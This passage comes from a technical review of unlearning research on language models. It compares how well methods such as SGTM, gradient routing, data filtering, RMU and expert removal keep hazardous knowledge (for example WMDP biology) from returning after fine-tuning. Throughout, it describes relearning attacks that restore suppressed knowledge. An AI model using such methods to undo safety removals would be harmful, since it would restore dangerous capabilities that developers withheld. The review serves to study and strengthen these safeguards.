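The true location did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. The researchers also compared how well each copy had forgotten when its general usefulness had dropped to 95% of the original level. On this measure, the true location did better in five of the eight comparisons. All sixteen p-values were above 0.3. A smaller experiment with fictitious personal records gave areas of 0.482 for the true location and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

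A high p-value doesn't prove that two conditions are equal, especially with five runs of each. But the average difference in area between paired runs never exceeded 0.018, so any benefit from the true location is probably small.

All four methods train toward a general goal, such as making an answer less likely, without specifying which values the chosen vectors should return to. To test whether the true location would help if the training signal were more direct, Lee and colleagues trained the Llama copies to match the MLP output of the ideal model from the first step in every layer. Changing the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the true ones. They concluded that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of weights.

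These results count against the clean-removal hypothesis's claim about damage to other knowledge. They do not show whether fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge, because Lee and colleagues did not fine-tune the models again after unlearning.

There is good reason to expect the two copies to differ at that stage. In the copy with the random location, unlearning left the vectors that store the forget set unchanged. They still hold the information, so by Deeb and Roger's criterion nothing has been removed. The changed vectors only cancel the information's effect on the output, and fine-tuning that disturbs the cancellation could bring the answers back. In the copy with the true location, unlearning could have erased the information, but it may not have. A tenth of a model's value vectors is a large region, and training may have suppressed the answers with changes inside it instead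 of returning the vectors to the values they had before they stored the forget set.

### LACUNA and the return of planted knowledge

Boglioni and colleagues planted knowledge on a larger scale and tested whether it came back. The two LACUNA models, a smaller OLMo2 and a larger OLMo3, learned 1,200 synthetic personal profiles during continued pretraining. The profiles formed six groups, and no two groups shared any of their planted weights. The training data also included 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, which could change every weight. (*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that masks gradients from the start of training.)

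The regions could not be much smaller, because neither model memorized the profiles to a usable degree with 1% or 2% of the weights per group. After planting, the researchers taught the models to answer questions by training LoRA additions in the last two layers, which contain no planted weights. They assigned three groups to the forget set and three to the retain set, so the knowledge to be removed occupies 15% of the eligible weights. The tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers, with 100 profiles to forget and 100 to retain for each.

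The experiments compared four unlearning methods. AlphaEdit rewrites MLP output matrices in a few early and middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept diverge, and changes only those modules. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO that needs no copy of the original model, and it can change weights anywhere. OracleGrad is an idealized method that receives the true location of the knowledge and changes only the weights there.

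To measure localization precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how much unlearning had changed it, or by how far the change had reversed the effect of planting. Precision is the probability that a random weight inside the true location scores higher than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They calculated it with several scoring rules and kept the most favorable result for each unlearning method.

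They then attacked each unlearned model by fine-tuning it on the details of other people, which it had memorized and never unlearned. Next they prompted it about the forgotten profiles 200 times and counted a profile as leaked if the right detail appeared at least once. The table shows the results for email addresses. Its middle columns give the percentage of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the models still predicted correctly before the attack.

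| Method | Precision (1B) | Still correct before attack (1B) | Still correct before attack (7B) | Leakage after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | High |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | High |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | Moderate |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | Lowest |

OracleGrad's precision is high by design, since it can change only weights in the true location. The precision is probably below 1 because some of those weights hardly moved. Boglioni and colleagues take OracleGrad's low leakage as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge, whereas imprecise unlearning only hides it.

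The pattern did not hold for every kind of detail. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, although its precision was again close to 0.5. In one comparison of license numbers, the two methods leaked exactly the same profiles, which suggests that some profiles are hard to unlearn. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model. That model generally leaked much less than the smaller one, and the researchers don't know whether it is more resistant or their attack is too weak at that size.

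The low precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The planted weights are scattered at random, so every large matrix contains roughly the same share of them, and a method that selects whole matrices or modules has no better ones to select. Boglioni and colleagues also tried planting the profiles in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized them about equally well. That version would have given the localization methods specific components to find, but the researchers chose the scattered one because it works with any model architecture.

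### Whether the two studies conflict

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from unlearning in the true location, while Boglioni and colleagues found a considerable one. These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and Boglioni and colleagues measured leakage after further training. Unlearning in the true location could do as much damage as unlearning elsewhere and still last longer.

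But LACUNA gives only weak evidence that it does last longer, because the methods had not made the models forget equally well before the attack. On the smaller model, the methods rank the same by leaked email addresses as by how much the models still remembered beforehand. A model that still predicts 17.7% of the tokens correctly has less to relearn than one that predicts 1.6%. On license numbers, where the smaller model had forgotten almost everything with either method (0.9% for SimNPO and 0.1% for OracleGrad), leakage was the same for both. Incomplete forgetting may not explain everything, though. On the larger model, MemFlex had made the model forget email addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad had, yet Boglioni and colleagues describe it as highly susceptible to the attack on them.

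The methods also had different training objectives. OracleGrad combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO, like NPO, makes smaller updates as the model forgets, while gradient ascent does not. This difference could have made OracleGrad's forgetting deeper regardless of where it took place. Hu and colleagues found that relearning succeeded less often after longer unlearning, so depth alone can matter. Separating depth from location would require running SimNPO inside the true location or OracleGrad's objective outside it, and LACUNA's published results include neither.

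None of the methods edited only the wrong place, either. SimNPO's precision of 0.515 means it changed weights inside and outside the true location to about the same extent. Comparing it with OracleGrad therefore shows how an edit across the whole model differs from an edit limited to the right 15%. The experiments lack a control that limits the edit to a random 15%.

That control would also help to explain why SimNPO damaged the 7-billion-weight model more than OracleGrad did. SimNPO lowered the model's scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5. This difference seems to contradict the finding by Lee and colleagues that the true location spares no more knowledge than a random one. But they limited both of their copies to 10% of the value vectors, and freezing most of a model may protect its general abilities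 whichever weights remain free to change.

The attack probably favored OracleGrad. It repeats the procedure that taught the models to answer questions, which trained only the last two layers. SimNPO can edit those layers, so the attack can directly counteract its changes there, but OracleGrad can't, so the attack never trains a weight that OracleGrad changed. Hong and colleagues recovered most of a model's original predictions by restoring MLP coefficients in its last two or three layers, though copying the answer may explain part of that result. If SimNPO works partly through those layers, it is especially vulnerable to this attack. An attacker with the weights of an open model could train all of them, including the ones that OracleGrad changed.

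Email addresses are also easier to guess than license numbers, because many contain the owner's name. Fine-tuning on other people's addresses could teach a model the usual format, and with 200 attempts it might then produce some correct addresses that it no longer stores. All the methods would benefit from such guesses, so guessing alone wouldn't explain their ranking, but it makes the number of leaks an unreliable measure of how much knowledge survived.

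### Comparisons with random weights

A later paper, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026), added some of the missing controls. It used the larger LACUNA model to compare ten ways of choosing which weights to change, including random choice. All ten could change the same number of weights and were tested with the same objectives. The score was the amount of forgetting minus the damage to other abilities, averaged over 12 runs.

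With SimNPO as the objective, random choice scored 1.04, the lowest of the ten, and the best method scored 1.75. With NPO, random choice scored 5.11, one method scored slightly lower, and the best reached 6.54. Nearly all the methods therefore beat random choice, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found when they compared three localization methods with random vectors. The ranking also depended heavily on the objective. The Projected Causal method came first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO.

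These differences can't show that the better methods found the planted location. Qian and colleagues selected whole columns of MLP matrices, each corresponding to one neuron's value vector. LACUNA scatters its planted weights at random, so every column contains about the same proportion of them, and no selection of columns comes close to the true location. The better methods must have benefited from something else, perhaps choosing neurons that are especially active on the forget set. The comparison did not include the true location.

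In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in LoRA additions or in the model's original weights. Their localization score separated the two cases almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then used NPO to unlearn each of 36 facts twice, once in the LoRA additions and once in the original weights. Unlearning in the LoRA additions worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. The place that stored the fact was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of them.

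The better place for unlearning a fact matched its storage location about as often as one would expect by chance. This doesn't mean that the location of a fact is misleading, because one of the two places was better for unlearning almost everything. If half of the facts were stored in each place, as the study's matched pairs suggest, a place that is always better will match the storage location half the time. The experiment does show that an edit can work better away from the stored fact, at least on a score based on forgetting and damage. Qian and colleagues leave stronger attacks on the forgotten knowledge to future research.

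The best example of a random control comes from image classification. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) made a small network forget one class of images at a time. They changed either the weights with the largest gradients on that class, an equal number of randomly chosen weights, or all the weights, and kept the objective, learning rate and amount of training the same.

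They then tested how easily the forgotten class could be recovered from the network's activations, and found the three conditions statistically equivalent. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, recovery was about 52 percentage points higher than in a network retrained without the class, so none of the three had come close to erasing it. One reason for the similarity is that about 92% of the gradient's energy was already in the final layers before the researchers selected any weights, so all three conditions changed the network in much the same place.

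Habbati and colleagues inferred the important weights from gradients, so their results don't show what would happen at a known location. They also read the class from activations instead of retraining the network to restore it. But unlike the language-model studies, they compared chosen and random weights under the same objective and used an equivalence test, which can support the claim that two conditions give the same result. The p-values reported by Lee and colleagues can show only that no difference was detected.

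### The experiment that would decide

No published study has unlearned the same planted knowledge in its true location and in a random location of equal size, then tried to restore it by training all the weights. The design by Lee and colleagues already includes both locations, a shared objective, and a reference model that was never trained on the forget set, so it needs little more than the restoration step. Their experiments ran on two graphics processors, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

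Both copies would first have to forget equally well. The experimenters could stop unlearning when the average probability of the forgotten answers reaches the same low level in both, and check the result with reworded questions. Probability is a better criterion than the share of tokens a model gets right, because that share can reach zero while the probability is still falling. The copies should also retain similar general ability.

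The experimenters could attack each copy by training it on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the others, as Deeb and Roger did. The facts should be as hard to guess as random license numbers, so that correct answers must come from memory. Running the same attack on the reference model would show how many of the test answers can be inferred from the training facts alone. Recording accuracy every few steps, at several learning rates, would give a recovery budget for each copy.

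The attacker should be able to train every weight, but a second attack with LoRA is worth including. Yoon and colleagues found that, after unlearning that had changed all the weights, LoRA restored forgotten content faster than full fine-tuning. If the two attacks led to different conclusions about location, a result from only one of them would be weak evidence of what a real attacker could achieve.

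The clean-removal hypothesis predicts a larger recovery budget for the copy unlearned in the true location. If location has no effect, the curves of the two copies should coincide within a margin chosen in advance. If they do coincide, a third copy would help explain why. In this copy, the experimenters would reset the chosen vectors to their values before the facts were planted, which removes the facts completely. If this copy resisted the attack and the copy unlearned by training in the true location did not, the unlearning method would be at fault, because it failed to remove the facts even when applied to the right location.

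The experiment would have to be repeated with several random choices of location. Lee and colleagues used five, whereas LACUNA provides one set of planted locations for each model. LACUNA is still useful for a second round, because its models learned the profiles mixed with ordinary text during continued pretraining. Its six groups occupy 30% of the eligible weights, which leaves room for a random 15% that overlaps neither the forget set nor the retain set.

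This comparison wouldn't test the cheap-undo hypothesis, which concerns how concentrated an edit is, because both edits would cover the same number of weights. The experimenters could test it with the same models by restricting unlearning to random sets of 5%, 15% and 50% of the weights outside the planted location, again until all the models had forgotten equally well. None of these edits could erase the planted facts, so any difference in the recovery budget would come from how widely each edit spread the suppression.

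## Training a model to keep a subject in chosen weights

The planted-location experiments stored facts in known weights and then tested whether an unlearning method could remove those facts. A developer who controls pretraining can instead confine a subject to a few chosen weights from the start. Deleting those weights should then remove the subject without an unlearning method. This design is the most favorable test of the clean-removal hypothesis, because the developer knows which weights hold the subject and can delete all of them.

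### Gradient routing

During training, backpropagation works backward from the model's error and computes a gradient for every weight, which determines how that weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these gradients, depending on the training example. They replace an activation a with

$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

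Here m is a mask, usually 0 or 1, that the experimenter sets for each example. The term stop(a) has the same value as a, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. So a′ always equals a, and the mask doesn't change the model's output. When m is 0, no gradient passes back through the activation, so the example doesn't update the weights that feed into it by that path.

Cloud and colleagues remove a subject by adding new neurons to some layers, training the model from scratch while steering updates from the forget set into those neurons, and then deleting them. A few steps of fine-tuning on the retain set repair some of the damage.

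The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, a fifth of the data. After the deletion, they retrained the model on 64 of these stories and recorded the lowest error it reached on other forget stories. When every forget story was labeled, filtering, which means training without any of those stories, resisted retraining best. Gradient routing left a higher error than RMU, but the difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for the general damage that routing had done, so deleting a known location gave no clear advantage over ordinary unlearning in this test. When some forget stories were unlabeled, though, gradient routing resisted retraining better than every alternative, including filtering.

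In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers steered updates into chosen neurons for only 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage was initially greater on general text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and for 20 steps on two WMDP examples. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The removal had therefore been selective, though fine-tuning on two examples is a weak attack.

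### Selective Gradient Masking

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the method of *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, a model with 254 million weights learned from English Wikipedia, and the subject was biology. The reserved part of each layer was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Each article affected the weights in one of three ways:

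| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles labeled as biology | Normal | Gradients of all other weights set to zero | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the other articles | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining 90% | Normal | Normal | All |

The first rule keeps labeled biology out of the rest of the model. The second trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does little harm. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

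SGTM computes all the gradients in the normal way and discards the unwanted ones just before the weights change. LACUNA's masks restricted its planted profiles to chosen weights in a similar way, but in a model that had already finished pretraining. Cloud and colleagues had earlier blocked gradients at the activations, which also distorts the gradients of earlier weights and still lets the forget set change the matrices that write a block's output. On Wikipedia, this older version was much less efficient. It finished training with about the same losses as a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through its run.

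### Why unlabeled text goes to the same weights

Some articles without a biology label still contain biology, and training on them can change every weight. Much of this knowledge still ends up in the reserved weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They explain that training on labeled examples first builds features there that are useful for biology. These features then help the model predict unlabeled text about biology, which reduces the error and leaves less for the other weights to learn.

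Absorption can happen only if the reserved weights are active while the model trains on unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which sends each story through either a forget module or a retain module. Unlabeled forest stories went through the retain module, which learned about forests from them. As a result, deleting the forget module removed the subject only if every forest story had a label.

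*Beyond Data Filtering* measured the effect in smaller models that read children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. Its measure, leakage, is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the SGTM model's loss on Spanish, divided by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens the SGTM model had read. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the largest model, with 64 million weights, read 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from the Spanish text that the filter misses.

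Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The mechanism is less clear. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the other weights, so gradient size doesn't explain why those weights learned so little Spanish. Two languages are easier to separate than biology and medicine, which share vocabulary and facts.

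### Relearning biology

For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the Wikipedia model on equal parts biology and other text. They counted the steps until its loss on biology fell to that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. They ran the same test on the ordinary model after unlearning with RMU, and on two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles labeled as biology. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

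| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The often quoted result that SGTM is seven times as resistant to retraining is a comparison with RMU only. SGTM needed 8% more retraining steps than the weak filter and no more than the strict filter. After its reserved weights were removed, a model trained on biology articles was about as hard to retrain as a model never trained on those articles.

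SGTM's general performance was slightly worse than the filtered models', and a worse model might relearn more slowly for that reason alone. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose loss on general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had hidden some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

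The standard SGTM model had also learned little biology before the deletion, predicting it only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. Allowing biology articles to change more of the shared weights raised this to 70%. After the deletion, that version still predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the computing power, compared with 1% for the standard version and 4% to 5% for the filtered models. The version that had learned more biology therefore also kept more of it outside the reserved weights. It would be a better test of whether deletion prevents relearning, but the reported attacks used the standard version.

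### Models that never read the subject

If SGTM works by approximating a filtered model, filtered models indicate how slow relearning can be. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A weaker version ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

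The attackers fine-tuned each model for two passes over the WMDP biology forget set, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, with 16 sequences per step. They ran the attack twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected after pretraining.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains LoRA additions to scramble the model's activations on harmful text. The filtered models' scores didn't change. Harmless text can't teach a model facts about pathogens, so a rise in scores would have shown that the facts were still in the weights. Filtering removed the facts but not the ability to use them, since the filtered models answered well when a prompt contained a passage with the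 answer.

A filtered model can also relearn quickly, depending on the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to 1 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on papers from the medical database PubMed until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, whereas the weakly filtered Wikipedia model needed 85 million and the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million.

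Much of the difference probably comes from what the model had to learn. Predicting medical papers depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which a model can learn from a few examples, while answering WMDP questions requires particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also used the learning rate that worked fastest for each attack, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method slowed relearning without confining the subject to chosen weights. After every 50 steps of pretraining on filtered data, they took one step of gradient ascent, which could change any weight, on some of the removed medical documents. In the largest model, the attack then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. In the smallest, with 113 million weights, it needed three times as many as after filtering alone. Adding RMU to the largest filtered model after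 pretraining raised the number of tokens needed only from 100,000 to 150,000. None of these models had learned from the medical documents in the ordinary way, yet the number of tokens needed to restore the subject varied widely. It therefore depends on the state in which pretraining leaves the remaining weights, as well as on whether the subject is missing.

### Absent elsewhere, or compact

SGTM gathers biology knowledge in a small set of reserved weights and keeps it out of all the others. Either effect could explain why relearning is slow, but the second is the better explanation. An attacker has only the weights that remain after the developer deletes the reserved ones, so the number of deleted weights can hardly matter.

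In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to every MLP block of a model with 800 million weights, one for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module but updated the shared weights only half the time. In a second model, they trained the shared weights without the four subjects, then froze those weights and trained a separate LoRA addition on each subject. The two models held the subjects in different kinds of weights and learned them at different stages of training. But after the researchers removed the modules or additions and fine-tuned on 512 sequences from each removed subject, both models stayed close to models trained on filtered data. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after pretraining.

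This method also works only if the module is removed from the model. When Roland and colleagues scaled a module's output back up from zero, the ability returned to its normal level. An attacker who received the module's weights could do the same without any training.

The opposite case is a finished model, in which the knowledge has already spread. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with three mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that were used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Further training with masked gradients steered hazardous text toward the new experts and ordinary text away from them. They then removed the new experts and applied RMU to the remaining model. The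 table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instruction data with the life-science parts removed, so it probably restored old knowledge rather than teaching it again. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, it returned accuracy almost exactly to the level before RMU, recovering the knowledge RMU had suppressed but not the knowledge removed with the experts. This is some of the best evidence for the clean-removal hypothesis in large models, though the fine-tuning was not an attack with biology text, which would be harder to withstand.

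The removed part was small, however. When the researchers put the new experts back into the Qwen3.5 model after RMU, its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. The rest of the model had also held much of the same knowledge, since it scored 62.9% without the experts before RMU. A set of weights can be enough to produce an ability without being the only place that stores it, and relearning depends on what the other weights store.

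Jin and colleagues emphasize a lower figure, 42.8% for Qwen3.5 after fine-tuning. They got it by putting the new experts back, fine-tuning the whole model and then removing the experts again. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so 63.0% is the relevant result for their fine-tuning.

### Separating biology without deleting it

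Researchers can also use SGTM to test how a model's organization affects ordinary unlearning. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) set out to vary entanglement, the degree to which biology shares structure with other knowledge. They trained six 254-million-weight models on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps and normal training before that. They did not delete the reserved weights. To check that entanglement varied, they compared the models' final-layer activations on biology and on other text. The two sets of activations moved further apart on all three measures as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

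They then made each model unlearn biology with three methods, and measured how much the loss on other subjects had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, this damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the model without SGTM. With the third method, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, and the one with 20% SGTM steps did about as well as the most separated ones.

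Lee and colleagues found that restricting unlearning to the true location spared no more knowledge than restricting it to a random one. Wybitul and colleagues gave the unlearning methods no information about location, and separation still helped. Together, these results suggest that the damage depends more on how much the subjects overlap in the model than on whether the unlearning method edits the right place.

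Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM changes more than entanglement. It also concentrates biology in the reserved weights, so the experiment can't fully separate the two properties. The model in *Beyond Data Filtering* that used SGTM throughout had learned little biology. If the same happened here, the most separated models had less to forget, and an equal rise in loss may not mean equal forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues did not fine-tune the models after unlearning, so their results show the damage that removal causes but not whether biology would have returned more slowly.

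### Labels and scale

When every document on a subject is labeled correctly, SGTM has little advantage over filtering. Filtering is simpler and at least as resistant to relearning, and SGTM made training on general knowledge about 5% less efficient. Modules still have an advantage for a developer who wants several versions of a model. Roland and colleagues could use them to produce five versions with different abilities in one training run, while filtering needs a run for each.

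The comparison with filtering depends on how much of the data is labeled. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabeled, the filtered models predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the computing power. The model with modules predicted them only as well as an ordinary model trained with 60%. In the Spanish experiment, SGTM's advantage over filtering was greatest when the labels covered 40% to 80% of the Spanish text.

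O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running their classifier took only 0.83% of the computing power needed for training. The bigger drawback of filtering is that a cautious filter discards useful text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, but at that setting more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. SGTM loses less useful text because it can tolerate a classifier that misses more hazardous documents. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the SGTM model performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 62% of the computing power, compared with 33% for the strictly filtered model and 93% for the weakly filtered one.

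Most of this evidence comes from small models. The leakage measurements stop at 64 million weights and SGTM's relearning test at 254 million, which is too small for meaningful scores on WMDP. Roland and colleagues went up to 5 billion weights and found that both filtering and modules resisted fine-tuning better as the models grew. But they attacked every model with the same 512 sequences per subject, while the training data grew with the model, so the attack on the largest models was much smaller relative to their training data.

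Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn something, which would make each document a filter misses more dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but it tested models only up to 7 billion weights and warns that the trend could reverse in larger ones for this reason. If it does, absorption would become more valuable, provided it still works at that size.

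## Locating knowledge in ordinary models and then removing it

Most developers start from a finished model and have to infer where it stores the knowledge they want to change. The earliest such research tried to correct facts rather than remove them, and found that a fact's inferred location is a poor guide to where to edit.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Causal tracing is the patching procedure from the Space Needle example. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a run in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when the experimenter restores the clean activations at one token and a few neighboring layers:

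$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A layer with an effect near one carries enough information to restore the answer, and a layer with an effect near zero adds nothing.

ROME, a well-known editing method, rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one MLP. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers, it edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on tracing effects averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing can also guide the choice of layer for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried each edit at nine layers and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

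If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, editing success should rise with the tracing effect. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the share explained only to 94.8%.

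ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, a second model and a second set of facts. They also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to unlearning. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

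Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. This helps when correcting a fact but not when removing one, because the overridden information may still be in the weights. They did not fine-tune the edited models, so their results show which layers can be edited successfully but not whether those edits would survive fine-tuning.

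A successful edit also does not reliably show where a behavior is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) looked for attention heads that control how truthful a model's answers are. It picked 24 heads at random and searched for the best possible edit to each one separately. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as editing 16 heads together, even though a classifier could not accurately detect truthfulness from the activations of any of the five.

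### Looking a fact up and writing it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing fails as a guide to where to edit because it tends to find the wrong stage of factual recall. When a model states which sport an athlete plays, MLPs in early layers (the "fact lookup mechanism") first add information about the sport to the activations at the athlete's name. Later components (the "extraction mechanism") move that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word. A method that scores components by their effect on the output favors the extraction mechanism, which acts directly on the answer and serves many facts. An edit there can stop the model from stating a fact while the lookup components continue to supply it.

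The researchers studied Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and found the lookup components in two ways. For a set of 1,567 athletes in three sports, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. The probes became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the researchers chose the MLPs in those layers. Some attention heads in the same region also affected the result, but the researchers excluded them because earlier research had attributed the lookup mainly to MLPs.

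Probes need a small number of possible answers, so they don't work for CounterFact, a set of varied facts about people, places and things. For this dataset, the researchers used path patching, which disrupts a single connection between two components and measures the effect on the answer. They first looked for components that change the answer directly and classed them as extraction. Then they looked for MLPs that change the answer through those components and classed them as lookup.

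The localization methods don't separate the two mechanisms cleanly. In one set of 16 CounterFact facts, causal tracing selected 36% of the weights in the lookup MLPs and 30% of those in the extraction MLPs. Attribution patching, a faster approximation, selected 9% and 60% respectively, which fits the argument better.

### Relearning, task by task

Guo, Syed and colleagues compared locations by fine-tuning only the selected components until the model gave a chosen false answer, while additional loss terms preserved other facts and general ability. Like Deeb and Roger, they then retrained each edited model on half of the facts and tested it on the other half. This retraining lasted 20 iterations.

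| Task | Edit | True answers regained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Individual athletes | 16 or 64 athletes get a wrong sport | Up to 63% with causal tracing, about 20% with lookup |
| A whole sport | Every athlete in one sport becomes a golfer | 100% with every variant |
| CounterFact | 16 or 64 facts get a false answer | At most 7% with any variant |
| CounterFact in batches | 64 facts, edited 16 at a time | At most 7% with any variant |

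Only the first task separates the methods. When the edit covers a whole sport, a model retrained on half of the basketball players can generalize to the other half, so full recovery isn't evidence of what remained in the weights. On the two CounterFact tasks, the attack was too weak to restore much, as Guo, Syed and colleagues acknowledge. Even the least resistant models hardly recovered, so these tasks can't show that any location makes recovery harder.

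The gap between 63% and 20% on individual athletes is large, but it only compares lookup with causal tracing. The researchers also edited randomly chosen components, randomly chosen MLPs, all MLPs, and the whole model. Averaged over the three models, lookup was still the most resistant, but all four alternatives were competitive with it. The result therefore shows that editing the components chosen by causal tracing leaves a fact easy to recover, but it gives much weaker support to the clean-removal hypothesis.

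The 20% figure is also hard to interpret. A model that had lost all information about an athlete and guessed among three sports would be right about a third of the time. A lower score suggests that the model was still giving the false answers it had learned. Slow recovery in this test may partly reflect how firmly an edit installs a new answer, rather than how thoroughly it removes the old one.

Other tests favor lookup more clearly. In a separate experiment, the researchers made models unlearn the sport of every basketball player, then asked multiple-choice questions about the same players. The scores below show how often the models still answered correctly.

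| Components edited | Original format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
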